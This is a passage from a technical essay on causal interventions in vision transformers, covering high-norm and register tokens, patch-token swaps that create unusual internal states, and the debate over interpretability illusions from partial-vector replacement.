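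In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about what these tokens contain. Using sparse autoencoders on layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model, they found that the features of high-norm tokens mostly represented background texture, while those of register tokens more often represented objects and other high-level concepts. Removing the five most active features reduced the similarity between the original and altered representations by 0.31% for high-norm tokens and 48.17% for register tokens.

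This is limited evidence against the whole-image account. Varma and colleagues labeled the longest 2.37% of patch tokens as high-norm, a rule that selects some tokens even if none clearly stands out. Removing features with an autoencoder trained on all the model's tokens also had little effect, at 0.65%. The large effect for registers doesn't seem to depend on what the features represent, since removing the five least active features reduced similarity by 47.05%. Varma and colleagues measured changes in the model's internal representations, not in its predicted class, and studied one layer of one model. High-norm tokens may hold different information in other networks.

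Norm alone may not identify every unusual token. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) found isolated bright spots in attention maps that didn't correspond to high-norm tokens, and also found high-norm tokens in smaller models. The researcher should therefore record both the norm of each influential token and the attention it receives from the class token. If the effect comes from a few tokens that stand out on either measure, the researcher should mark them separately on the map.

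### Combinations that no photograph produces

A muzzle token from a real photograph is an ordinary vector by itself, but after a swap it is surrounded by tokens from a cat photograph. This combination probably never occurs in a normal run, so the prediction might reflect how the network handles such a mixture instead of how it classifies real photographs.

Izadi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for CAAP, but reply that the unusual states don't reduce performance in practice and that Vision Transformers seem robust to them. CAAP's good results on several tests support the claim that its maps are useful, but a sensible output doesn't show that the network produced it in the usual way.

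Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how far three common interventions move internal states away from normal ones. One shifts a state along the average difference between two groups, one replaces it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and one exchanges selected directions between two states. All three produced states that differed from normal states more than normal states differ from each other. None of the three swaps whole patch tokens.

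Their geometric argument still applies to whole-token swaps. Suppose all normal states lie in a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about 1.41$r$ from the centre. A whole-token swap mixes coordinates across tokens, though not within one. The 197 tokens of a ViT-B/16 form one vector of 151,296 numbers, and the swap replaces 768 of them, so the whole vector can be abnormal even if each token is normal.

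Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that normal inputs don't use. They stress that whether a departure is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. An unusual combination may be a serious problem for a claim about how the network recognises cats in ordinary photographs, but not for one about how it responds to that combination.

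In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect the pernicious cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways did nothing on the test sentences but could become active when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them.

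Measuring how unusual the replaced state was did not reliably identify interventions that worked through a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had detection scores of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Interventions that used a hidden pathway were often closer to normal states than those that worked properly. A researcher therefore can't rule out a hidden pathway just because the muzzle token looks normal.

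Liu and Chen had more success looking at later layers. They reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron they analysed within the range it had in normal runs with the same answer. If the answer lost much of its lead, it had depended on unusual activity. When they replaced the whole state at one position in the unmodified models, none of the successful replacements lost more than a typical lead. This is reassuring because this type of intervention is the closest to a patch-token swap.

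It is only partly reassuring, though, because the test detected 80–94% of successes that used hidden pathways with neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A muzzle among cat tokens might cause such a combination. The paired sentences were also very similar, whereas two photographs can differ in almost every patch.

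To adapt the test to image classifiers, a researcher could record each later neuron's range of activation over many ordinary photographs that the network classifies as "Border collie", then repeat the muzzle swap with neurons restricted to those ranges. If the shift disappeared, it probably depended on activity that ordinary collie photographs don't produce.

### Replacing only part of a token

Replacing part of a vector carries an additional risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that such a replacement can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their method replaces the part of a state $h$ that lies along a direction $v$ of length one:

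$$\tilde h = h + (v \cdot h_{donor} - v \cdot h)\, v$$

They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input $x$, its three internal values are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The value $h_1$ contains the input but does not affect the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

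Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, so their states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Replacing the part along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the recipient's state to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. The output matches the donor's only because the replacement activated $h_2$, while $h_3$ still has its old value, so the match does not show that the direction carries the input. Replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely gives $(5, 0, 1)$, which leaves the output at 1.

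Makelov and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences with the correct name. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although the layer as a whole contributed very little to the task. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label. The test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the next layer and checks whether the direction's effect on the output shrinks. In the tiny network, $h_3$ also fails this test, even though it carries the input. Replacing $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 after the removal. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. The directions in MLP layers gave the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although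 GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues relied mainly on changes in logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer.

The reply shows that the test can give false alarms and casts doubt on how often the problem occurs, but the risk remains. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as real facts about how a network works, which is reasonable if the goal is to learn what the network could do. But a researcher who wants to know which patch drives a prediction on an ordinary photograph needs a pathway that the network uses when it processes ordinary photographs.

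Liu and Chen's results suggest that searching for a direction makes the problem more likely. In their models with hidden pathways whose neurons left their normal range, 81–100% of an optimised direction's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. They also searched unmodified models, excluding the most obvious directions. About 30% of the successes on a grammar task seemed to rely on unusual activity in one 7-billion-parameter model, but none of 2,232 successes did in another model of similar size.

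Whole-token substitution avoids the trick in the tiny network because it replaces $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ together. Makelov and colleagues also argue that interventions on the residual stream are less prone to the problem than those inside an MLP. But something similar could happen between tokens. Suppose one sofa token adds 2 to the cat logit and its neighbour always subtracts 2. Replacing either one alone shifts the logit by 2 and makes that token look important, but replacing both shows that the pair has no net effect.

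Some refinements of patch substitution, such as exchanging only certain autoencoder features or subtracting an average to correct for a token's position, may also create a vector that doesn't match a token from any photograph. A whole-token swap avoids this problem, so researchers who use these methods should run it as well. If replacing part of a token has a much larger effect than replacing all of it, the partial replacement may have activated a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, or changed only one of two parts that normally cancel out.
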